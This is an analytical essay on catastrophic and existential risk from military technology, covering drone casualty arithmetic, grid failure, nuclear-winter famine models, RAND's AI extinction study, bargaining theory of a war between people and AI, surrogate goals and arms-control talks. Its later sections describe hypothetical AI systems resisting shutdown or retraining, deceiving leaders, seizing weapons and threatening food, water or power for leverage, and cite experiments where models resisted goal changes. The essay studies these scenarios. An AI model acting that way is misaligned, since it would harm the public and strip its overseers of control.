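Evidence about a smaller disaster is weak evidence about a larger one. Ukraine's blackouts show how people cope when neighbours can send generators, but not what would happen if the neighbours had no power either. A famine that killed five billion people would mostly kill those who depended on imports or on harvests in cold countries. The survivors would tend to be the people best placed to keep surviving, so nobody can extrapolate the chance of extinction from the death toll.

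### How many people could drones kill?

According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026), Ukrainian drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers. That year, Ukraine's forces expected to receive 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). That is about 12.5 FPV drones for each soldier killed or seriously injured. The ratio is crude because many drones attacked vehicles, other types of drone caused some of the casualties, and the casualty figure is one side's claim.

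Production has grown since then, though estimates differ. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine aims to double production from 10 million drones a year to 20 million. Independent analysts cited by TechRadar expect only 5 or 6 million in 2026. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries rose almost 3.7 times from the same period of 2025, which fits Zelensky's figure better. Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026).

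On the higher figures, the two countries together make 17.3 million drones a year. At 12.5 drones per casualty, these could kill or badly injure about 1.4 million people a year, or one in every 6,000 people alive. The table extends this calculation to the whole world, using a price of $350 per drone, the middle of the range Just Security gives for Ukrainian FPV drones.

| Drones per person hit | Drones needed for 8.3 billion people | Years at present output | Cost |
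|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 (Ukraine, 2025) | 104 billion | 6,000 | $36 trillion |
| 2 | 16.6 billion | 960 | $5.8 trillion |
| 1 | 8.3 billion | 480 | $2.9 trillion |

Even if every drone killed one person, today's factories would need nearly five centuries to build enough drones to kill everyone. Cost is a weaker obstacle, since governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024 alone.

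The result depends on several assumptions. Unprepared civilians would be much easier to hit than the soldiers in Ukraine, who hide, jam signals and shoot back. Production growth matters even more. Ukraine made only 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022. If the combined output of 17.3 million doubled every year, it would pass 104 billion a year after 13 years, although no army has a use for that many and there may not be enough batteries. Software could also replace the pilots, whose numbers limit how many drones an army can use at once.

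In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, estimates the cost of mass killing with pilotless drones. Aguirre assumes that tiny anti-personnel drones cost $100 each, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the cost, so each death costs $400. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, far less than a nuclear weapons programme, and the drones might fit in one shipping container.

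Aguirre concludes that such drones would be weapons of mass destruction, because one person could kill many people with little help. That seems right if the weapons work as described, but a weapon that can devastate a city does not necessarily threaten human survival. Small drones fly tens of kilometres at most, so to kill everyone, an attacker would have to bring them within reach of every village on Earth while people who knew what was happening went into hiding or attacked the launch sites.

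### A year without electricity

Drones could endanger far more people by destroying what people need to survive. A long failure of the electricity grid would probably do the most harm, because nearly every other service needs power.

Water supplies fail early in a blackout. Storage tanks may keep the taps running for a day or so after the pumps stop, and untreated sewage then begins to reach rivers. Generators run only while they have diesel, and refineries and filling stations need electricity to supply it. Without diesel, lorries stop delivering food, and city shops hold only several days' worth. A fertiliser shortage would affect food supplies from the next growing season. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from air and, mostly, natural gas, and roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with it. A three-week blackout may barely affect the harvest, but one that lasts a year could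 ruin it.

Estimates of how many people would die differ enormously. The best-known figure comes from a 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion high above a country can produce such a pulse, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. A congressman asked William Graham, the head of a US commission on the subject, about a novel in which nine in ten Americans die within a year. Graham said this was in the right range, because a rural economy might support only about 30 million people. He was judging how many people could live off the land, and did not cite a model of who would die or when.

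Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 0.09 percent of the population. The same share of 340 million Americans would be 306,000 people. If nine in ten Americans died, the toll would be 306 million, a thousand times as many. The storm itself caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths, but the mainland sent fuel, food and generators, so the island's experience is too hopeful a guide to a blackout across a whole continent. It still shows that months without mains power need not kill most people.

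Experts also disagree about how likely such a blackout is. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, concluded in 2019 that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but probably not the whole United States. Critics replied that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse.

A country that loses its grid can import fuel and spare parts, as Ukraine has done. If every country lost power at once, none would have much to send. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modelled harvests after a worldwide power loss. They estimated that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers still had stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, and by 35 to 48 percent once those stocks ran out. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers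 use less of these supplies.

Farmers feed roughly a third of the world's cereals to animals, so the smaller harvest might still support most people if they ate that grain instead. Getting food to large cities without diesel would be a harder problem than the smaller harvest. Billions of people could plausibly die, but nobody has a good estimate.

A war fought without nuclear weapons seems unlikely to shut down every power grid. Drones would have to strike power networks on every continent. Malicious code could spread further, as NotPetya did, but grids use many kinds of equipment, and engineers can sometimes operate it by hand. After a cyberattack cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within about six hours by closing the circuit breakers manually.

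### Soot, cold and famine

Nuclear war could cause famine even in countries that nobody attacks. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and if enough buildings burn together, the fires may merge into a firestorm whose rising air carries soot many kilometres up. Rain usually clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms and rises further while the ground below becomes colder and darker. Growing seasons shorten, and less rain falls.

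Missile silos in a desert contain little that burns, so the amount of soot depends heavily on whether the two sides hit cities. Countervalue targeting in one war could therefore cause food shortages on another continent.

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated the resulting famine. They combined climate, crop and fishery models to simulate the effects of wars that put different amounts of soot into the stratosphere. The first three rows of the table describe a war between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war in which nuclear weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

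| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, temperatures over cropland fall by as much as 15°C, and the main crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war.

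The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of what they now feed to animals, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on. In the same model, an end to food trade would leave about 5 percent of the world's people without enough food even if harvests were normal. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough for everyone if countries shared food equally, households wasted none and people ate all the animal feed. That amount of soot could starve 2.5 billion people or hardly anyone, depending on how people used and shared food. Countries that had just fought a nuclear war would be unlikely to share food equally, but countries that stayed out of it might share some.

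The model also ignores emergency foods such as seaweed, which could save many people, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could kill many more. Even in the worst case, more than a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people would still have food, and Australia's harvests would hold up fairly well. Such a famine would be a global catastrophe, and many countries might collapse, but humanity would survive.

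### How much soot would rise high enough?

All these estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. One group of scientists, including Alan Robock of Rutgers, who co-wrote the famine study, expects a great deal to get there. Another, led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, expects much less.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner's group simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Robock and colleagues had earlier assumed that such a war would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Reisner's group found that only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, too little for a nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) points out that both groups used the same global climate model,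 so they disagree about how the fires would behave, not how the climate would respond to a given amount of soot.

Robock's group objected that Reisner's group had modelled a suburb with too little fuel, too much wind and dry air, and had simulated only 40 minutes. Moisture matters because it releases heat when it condenses into cloud, and the heat pushes smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's group reported further simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended its wind speed of 2.4 metres per second. The group accepted that the effect of clouds needed more work.

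Later research supports Robock on the role of clouds. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that simulations that leave out moisture greatly underestimate how high the smoke from a firestorm rises. But a nuclear bombing does not always cause a firestorm. Hiroshima had one, while Nagasaki apparently did not. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) modelled individual fires in the same India-Pakistan war and found that the cooling depended on how much fuel the fires had and how long they burned.

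Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling and weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because the ability to attack first is worth little to a country that would starve as a result. That is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises, and scientists who oppose nuclear weapons also have a preferred answer.

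At Congress's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not judge which of the existing studies was right. It found that the greatest uncertainties were what would burn, what the fires would emit, and how ecosystems and people would respond. It also thought that some earlier studies had assumed too many weapons. For a large war between major powers, it suggested modelling 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's worst case. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish its own study in 2027.

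The dispute matters most for small wars. For a war between India and Pakistan, Reisner's soot estimate is about one twenty-fifth of the amount Robock's group assumed. If the estimate for the largest war were too high by the same factor, 6 million tonnes would remain, slightly more than in the first row of the table. If that estimate were ten times too high, 15 million tonnes would remain, close to the amount that leaves 926 million people without food. This is only a rough check, because it applies one ratio to very different wars, but it suggests that a large attack on cities could cause a global famine even if Robock's group greatly overestimated the soot. The famine would be much smaller if Reisner's figures are right.

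### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three RAND researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

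RAND examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. In the nuclear scenario described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive leaders with false data or take control of weapons without permission. None of these led to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. In an earlier assessment of six global hazards, RAND (2024) also considered nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction.

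The other two scenarios worried the researchers more. They thought that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could eventually make the whole planet uninhabitable, though someone would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes without anyone stopping them. The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

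- It has the objective of causing human extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep working after the people who maintain its power supply and computers have died.

Military AI bears most directly on the second condition, because armed forces are connecting software to weapons anyway. It does less to meet the first, since a government that goes to war generally wants its country to survive. The fourth is hard to meet with present technology, because a war that destroyed power grids and data centres would also destroy what an AI needs to run.

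The researchers added that disasters could combine. A disease could lead to extinction without killing nearly everyone itself if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. A small population that survived the war would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Even so, several hundred thousand survivors could live on stored food for a time and then return to traditional farming if they were in places with soil and seeds. Fallout would shorten many lives but would probably not reach deadly levels in all of those places.

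The nuclear part of the argument is convincing because it hardly depends on who is right about soot. Even Xia's worst case leaves more than a billion people with food. The general conclusion is weaker, since three people's failure to find a path to extinction does not prove that none exists. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects that an AI which had taken control of the world could order some people to kill others and would have unlimited time to finish. That is a fair criticism of anyone who considers only a single attack, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have needed to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting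 shutdown. These abilities overlap with RAND's conditions, and AI systems have improved quickly since.

### Military AI as an existential risk

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. A technology can increase this risk even if it could not kill everyone itself.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, bases its military argument on competition. Fear of being the slower side may lead both armies to give up more control than either would like. A government that fears defeat may also accept some risk to humanity as a whole, because defeat seems the more immediate danger. Ukraine's interest in weapons that work without a radio link fits the claim about giving up control. The claim about accepting a risk to humanity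 goes further, and governments have sometimes resisted such pressure, for instance by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

Aguirre quantifies the danger of escalation. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades range from about 0.5 to 20 percent, and Aguirre expects such a war to kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raise the chance by a tenth of its value, for example from 10 percent to 11, the expected number of extra deaths is between 500,000 (0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion) and 140 million (0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion). Aguirre compares these figures with the number of soldiers whom machines might save, "tens of thousands at most", and concludes that this is a very poor exchange.

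The war in Ukraine has since weakened that comparison, because it has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. At the low end of Aguirre's range, autonomous weapons might save about as many lives as they take. At the high end, the argument still holds by a wide margin. But nobody has measured the increase of a tenth, and it could be a decrease instead if leaders react more calmly to losing machines than to losing crews.

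Aguirre also sees governing autonomous weapons as practice for governing more powerful AI. Both require rival governments to restrain themselves when each fears falling behind. Most AI researchers already oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, and few companies depend on them. If governments can't agree on such an unpopular weapon, they will probably find it harder to agree on AI that promises enormous wealth. An agreement on autonomous weapons would be only modest evidence that they could also agree on more powerful AI.

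The most plausible route from military AI to extinction may be indirect. After a great war, surviving governments might refuse to share information about new diseases, or lose control of biological weapons just as their health services were failing. They might also rush to build more powerful AI before their enemies recovered, and test it less. Suppose, for illustration, that a great war has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction directly, but raises the chance of extinction from other causes over the next century from 2 to 3 percent. The indirect effect would be 100 times as large as the direct one.

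War does not always weaken cooperation. The Second World War led to the atomic bomb, but also to the United Nations and the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Those agreements, however, followed a complete victory by one side, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A war between today's nuclear powers is unlikely to end in such a victory.

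## If an AI system is itself a party to the conflict

In every war described so far, governments or armed groups set the aims, and software at most chose how to pursue them. An AI system could also pursue its own aims, against people or another AI system. Saying that such a system wants an outcome means only that it plans and acts to bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything. No such war has happened, so most reasoning about one is theoretical.

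In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from the bargaining theory of war that Fearon applied to governments. Goldstein considers AI systems that have aims in conflict with people's, can predict how others will react, and have roughly as much power as people. Such systems would not need a state of their own to go to war. They might pool money and make decisions by online vote, or fight a government from inside its country, as rebels do in a civil war.

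### Why both sides should want a deal

Suppose people and an AI both want resources worth 100 points. If they fight, the war destroys 20 points, and people have a 90 percent chance of winning the remaining 80. (These numbers are invented.) War is then worth an average of 72 points to people (0.9 × 80) and 8 to the AI (0.1 × 80). As in the dispute between Arvania and Belmora, both sides prefer a range of deals to fighting. Here this bargaining range gives people between 72 and 92 points and the AI the rest.

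A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about the odds, as Arvania and Belmora did. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and even developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its aims. Some people may regard AI as a mere tool and assume they can't lose. Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not rule out a deal, since both sides may be unsure in the same way.

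### How a fast-growing AI closes the range

Trust is the harder problem. Suppose the dispute covers two decades, with 100 points at stake in each. A war in the first decade settles both but destroys 40 of the 200 points, leaving 160 for the winner. War now is therefore worth 144 points to people. If they make peace instead, they have to bargain again in the second decade, when the AI will be stronger.

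| AI's growth | People's chance of winning in the second decade | Most they can get in the second decade | Most they can get from peace over both decades | Value to them of war now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 68 | 168 | 144 |
| Fast | 10% | 28 | 128 | 144 |

With slow growth, the AI could expect 32 points (0.4 × 80) from a war in the second decade, so people can keep up to 68. With fast growth, it could expect 72, so people can keep at most 28. In that case, people would do better by attacking at once, even if the AI gave them everything in the first decade.

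Both sides would still prefer some deals to war. For example, if people got 150 points over the two decades, the AI would get 50, more than the 16 it could expect from fighting now. But the AI would have to promise to take only 50 points in the second decade, when it could get 72 by force, and nothing would enforce that promise.

In this example people have the stronger reason to strike first, because they are the side losing power. Goldstein compares this with Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that expects such an attack may try to strike first. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger in the next negotiation, and if it accepts an off switch, it becomes weaker.

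Goldstein's main remedy is to cap the growth of AI abilities. In the example, holding people's later chance of winning at 60 percent would restore the bargaining range. But someone has to enforce the cap. AI abilities have grown fast in recent years, so a rapid shift in power is plausible, but test scores do not show how quickly the odds of winning a war would change.

### Cities on only one side

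A war can stay limited if both sides observe some restriction, such as sparing cities. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Schelling argued that enemies settle on such limits through focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognise, like a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. It helps if the line matters to both sides. McNamara's offer to spare Soviet cities made sense because the Soviet Union could spare American cities in return. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare. Its computers may even be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people.

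Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing "price lists" that match each human city with a cluster of computers. Such a list would make the computers hostages, but it would have little effect on an AI that could copy itself elsewhere.

### Could trade keep the peace?

One objection is that people and AI systems might gain so much from trade that neither would want a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, but they think that under present law the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Companies own AI systems and have good commercial reasons to switch off or retrain a system whose aims differ from the company's, which gives the system a reason to resist.

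A contract not to attack would not help, because the attack might leave nobody to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a medicine. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The expected value of many future trades could then exceed the value of winning a war. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would work less well, partly because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems improved.

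In the two-decade example, peace on the best terms would again be worth more to people than attacking if trade added more than 8 points a decade and war would end that trade.

But people need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may find work even if AI is better at everything, because an AI's time could be worth more on other tasks. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi points out that their proposal assumes AI systems will still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. If robots could do that work for less than it costs to feed a person, trade would protect people much less.

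Some proposals rely on smaller bargains. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI that dislikes gambling might accept a small, certain payment to cooperate. People could credibly promise such payments because they are small, and could build a record of making them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that refusing an AI something easy to provide can needlessly turn it into an opponent. Both proposals assume the AI wants little or fears risk. Neither would satisfy a system with open-ended ambitions and a good chance of achieving them.

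An AI much more powerful than people might not need to bargain with them. Goldstein accepts that his model would not apply to such an AI, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills. This limits the argument considerably, because an AI that grows fast enough to close the bargaining range may not stay evenly matched with people for long. It might avoid a fight until it was strong enough to win easily.

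Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, or deceived people when doing so served a goal in their instructions. These results are some evidence for one step of the argument, that AI systems resist correction, but they do not establish that an AI would keep the same aims for years, coordinate with others or fight a war.

### What would such an AI attack?

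Goldstein says little about which assets an AI would attack, so the answers here are purely theoretical inferences from what the AI would need.

An AI needs electricity and computers. If it plans to keep running after the war and can't quickly replace power stations and chip plants, it has good reason to capture them intact. A government at war with it might be more willing to destroy them. But an AI with a secure supply of electricity elsewhere would have the usual military reason to destroy a power station that supplied its opponents.

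Machines also need maintenance. As long as people do that work, the AI has a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers and water engineers they depend on. This reason applies only to the people the AI needs, and it would disappear if robots could run the power stations, make the chips and repair one another.

Food and drinking water would be the most exposed if an AI were a party to the conflict. An AI whose aims required people to be dead or helpless would have a reason to destroy grain stores. It could do so without losing anything it used, and people could not retaliate in kind. Waterworks are a less clear target, because many data centres and power stations use water for cooling. Communications are less clear still, since an AI may use the same cables as everyone else. It might prefer to take over a network and shut people out, but it could destroy broadcasting stations and telephone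 exchanges that only people needed. Even widespread attacks would not necessarily cause extinction, because some survivors could feed themselves.

An AI might instead threaten these assets to get something from people, such as more computing power or a promise not to switch it off. Schelling called this the power to hurt, and it gives the AI a reason to leave most of the assets intact. The threat can work only if people have something the AI can't easily take and believe that giving in would end the threat. A fast-growing AI would find it hard to convince them of that, because it could come back later and demand more.

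### When people are bystanders

A conflict between AI systems could also kill people even if the systems were not hostile to humans. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If both do so before either can check on the other, the demands add up to 120 percent and neither successor can back down. The agenda mentions a war between AIs that wipes out humanity, but only as an illustration.

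Such an AI might even care a little about people. Suppose it gains 10 points from a tough demand if its rival gives way and loses 20 if they clash, and the chance of a clash is 20 percent. Its expected gain is 4 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). People would lose 1,000 points in a clash, because both AIs would attack the power grids that supply each other's computers. If the AI gives people's losses 1 percent of the weight it gives its own, their losses reduce its expected gain by 2 points (0.2 × 1,000 × 0.01), and it still makes the demand. It would hold back only if that weight were above 2 percent.

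An AI that cares a great deal about people creates a different danger. Tobias Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that if a system has learned what people value, a rival AI may threaten to kill people to extort concessions from it. People would then be hostages in a dispute that may have nothing to do with them. This could happen even if the rival bears them no ill will, as long as it wants something from the system and is able to hurt them.

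### Giving the blackmailer something harmless to threaten

Baumann's proposed defence is a surrogate goal, something extra and harmless that an agent cares about so that threats target it instead of what matters. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld from 2016.

In Baumann's example, an agent that wants to stay alive also comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening murder. Ideally, the agent is as likely to pay as it would be under a death threat, but if it refuses and the blackmailer follows through, nobody dies. An AI running a power grid might similarly object as much to a rival burning money as to the rival spending the same amount to wreck a transformer.

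Baumann sets several conditions for this to work:

- The extra goal must not distract the agent from its real ones. The sphere is suitable because such spheres hardly ever exist.
- One act must not harm both goals. If the extra goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both at once.
- The blackmailer must believe that the agent really cares about the sphere.
- Threatening the sphere should be about as attractive as the original threat. If it is much easier, there will be more blackmail. If it leaves the blackmailer worse off, the blackmailer may punish the agent for adopting it, and would aim that punishment at what the agent originally valued.

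These conditions can conflict. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that people judge an agent's values partly by what it does. An agent that never uses resources to prevent spheres gives them no reason to believe it cares. Baumann hopes developers can make an AI's goals visible in some other way.

A blackmailer may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that killing someone costs less than buying platinum. The agent can compensate by making the sphere a more attractive target, but this weakens its bargaining position. Having many agents causes further problems. If each member of a family adopts a different surrogate goal, a blackmailer who wants to frighten them all at once may go back to the death threat.

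Harmless threats can also encourage recklessness. If the people who set an AI's demands know that a clash won't hurt them, they may demand more, which gives the other side less reason to cooperate. The CLR agenda therefore suggests that an AI may need a surrogate goal before anyone decides how hard it should bargain. It also warns that a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting one. An AI that may never change its values without human approval could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve it.

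### Replacing a war with a harmless clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a more formal version. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a dispute that leaves every side at least as well off, however the dispute would have gone otherwise. In the paper's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies, each loses 3 points.

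The countries instead instruct their commissions to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions should then be as cautious as before, but if both demand the desert, each country actually gains 1 point. This assumes that the commissions play both versions the same way, and that each country's instructions are public and binding.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that side payments make such agreements possible in more games. In one version of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the agreement cuts each driver's loss in a crash from 9 points to 2. The method again relies on binding joint commitments, which Goldstein thinks people and a fast-growing AI would lack. It seems better suited to two AIs that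 could inspect each other's instructions.

Surrogate goals also protect only against coercion. If an AI bombs a power station to shut down its rival's computers, or hits a hospital by accident, there is no threat for a surrogate goal to redirect.

### A test on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the models to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

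Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Retraining a model on examples worked much better, as did a method with three prompts. With the first prompt, the model judged whether the threat was harmless. With the second, it rewrote the threat as the ordinary threat, and with the third, it responded to the rewritten version. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by only about 1 to 5 percentage points.

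The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now obsolete. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against this. Newer models may also be poor at this kind of reasoning, since the CLR agenda describes current ones as mostly poor at thinking about safe Pareto improvements.

The results suggest that developers can make a model respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a real one, at least when the model has only two options. The experiment did not test whether a threatener would choose the harmless version, because the scenarios fixed every threat in advance. A rival AI would have to believe the surrogate goal was real before it threatened to burn its money rather than attack a power station.

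## What arms control covers and leaves out

A surrogate goal would matter only if an AI system bargained on its own behalf. Governments are negotiating over a more immediate problem, the weapons their own armies control. Most of these talks are about stopping machines from choosing whom to kill. Negotiators pay much less attention to attacks on power stations and data centres, and governments deal with nuclear escalation separately.

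The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In September 2026, after more than ten years of talks, a group of government experts agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. The text is not binding, but it is the closest governments have come to common rules.

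### A definition about killing

According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the text covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life".

A narrow definition of lethal weapons would leave out a drone that targets electrical transformers. In 2025 Singapore argued that the term should mean weapons "designed to kill", and Israel, South Korea and the United States also wanted restrictive readings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*. Norway objected that this would limit the discussions to anti-personnel weapons. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* gives the chair's compromise, under which a weapon still counts even if someone uses it only to damage objects.

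According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record an understanding on the last day of the September talks that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. A drone that carries explosives to an empty substation should therefore count, because it could also kill a technician. Software that switches off a power grid is a harder case. People may die days later, when a hospital runs out of diesel, and it is unclear whether such deaths would bring the software under the definition.

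The definition may also cover more than the weapon itself. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and software, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. Any part that could contribute to an attack might then count as a component and need legal review. On that reading, a data centre that sorts targets for drones could be part of a weapon system.

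But an AI decision-support system falls outside the definition as long as an officer approves each target. The definition therefore excludes Lavender, the Gospel and Maven, at least as their users describe them, although these systems have reportedly contributed to far more attacks than fully autonomous weapons have.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which using such weapons would not risk breaking the law, since a soldier in the camera's view may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The ban would not cover a drone that targets only fuel tanks, but it would have covered the swarm near Bakhmut if that swarm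 worked as its developer says.

### A tank, a bridge and a propane tank

The ICRC proposes a separate rule for objects, under which armed forces could use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Existing law also lets armed forces attack objects that qualify as military objectives by location, purpose or use, but under this rule a person would have to select those.

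| Object | Usual legal basis for an attack | Could an autonomous weapon select it under the ICRC rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Nature | Yes |
| Road bridge | Location or use | No |
| Propane tank at a petrol station | None, unless it supplies an armed force | No |

The ICRC's reason is that an object's use can change between launch and impact. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time a drone finds it, whereas a tank remains a military vehicle. The rule therefore addresses much of the problem of approving a whole category of targets for a week. Software could not select substations, so it would no longer have to work out whether one still supplied a drone factory.

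Armies have serious objections. Many of the vehicles that supply troops at the front, where jamming makes autonomy most useful, are ordinary vans and lorries. An army could make its supplies harder to attack by moving them from military trucks to civilian ones, which would endanger civilian drivers. A force fighting insurgents might find hardly any targets that are military by nature. A commander who can't use an autonomous drone might use artillery instead, which could kill more bystanders. Some cases, such as a factory that has only ever made shells, would need further rules.

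These objections are much stronger for vehicles than for buildings. A bridge doesn't move, so an officer can select a specific one before launch and send a drone that finds its own way there. The rule would allow this but prohibit ordering a drone to attack any bridge it finds in the district.

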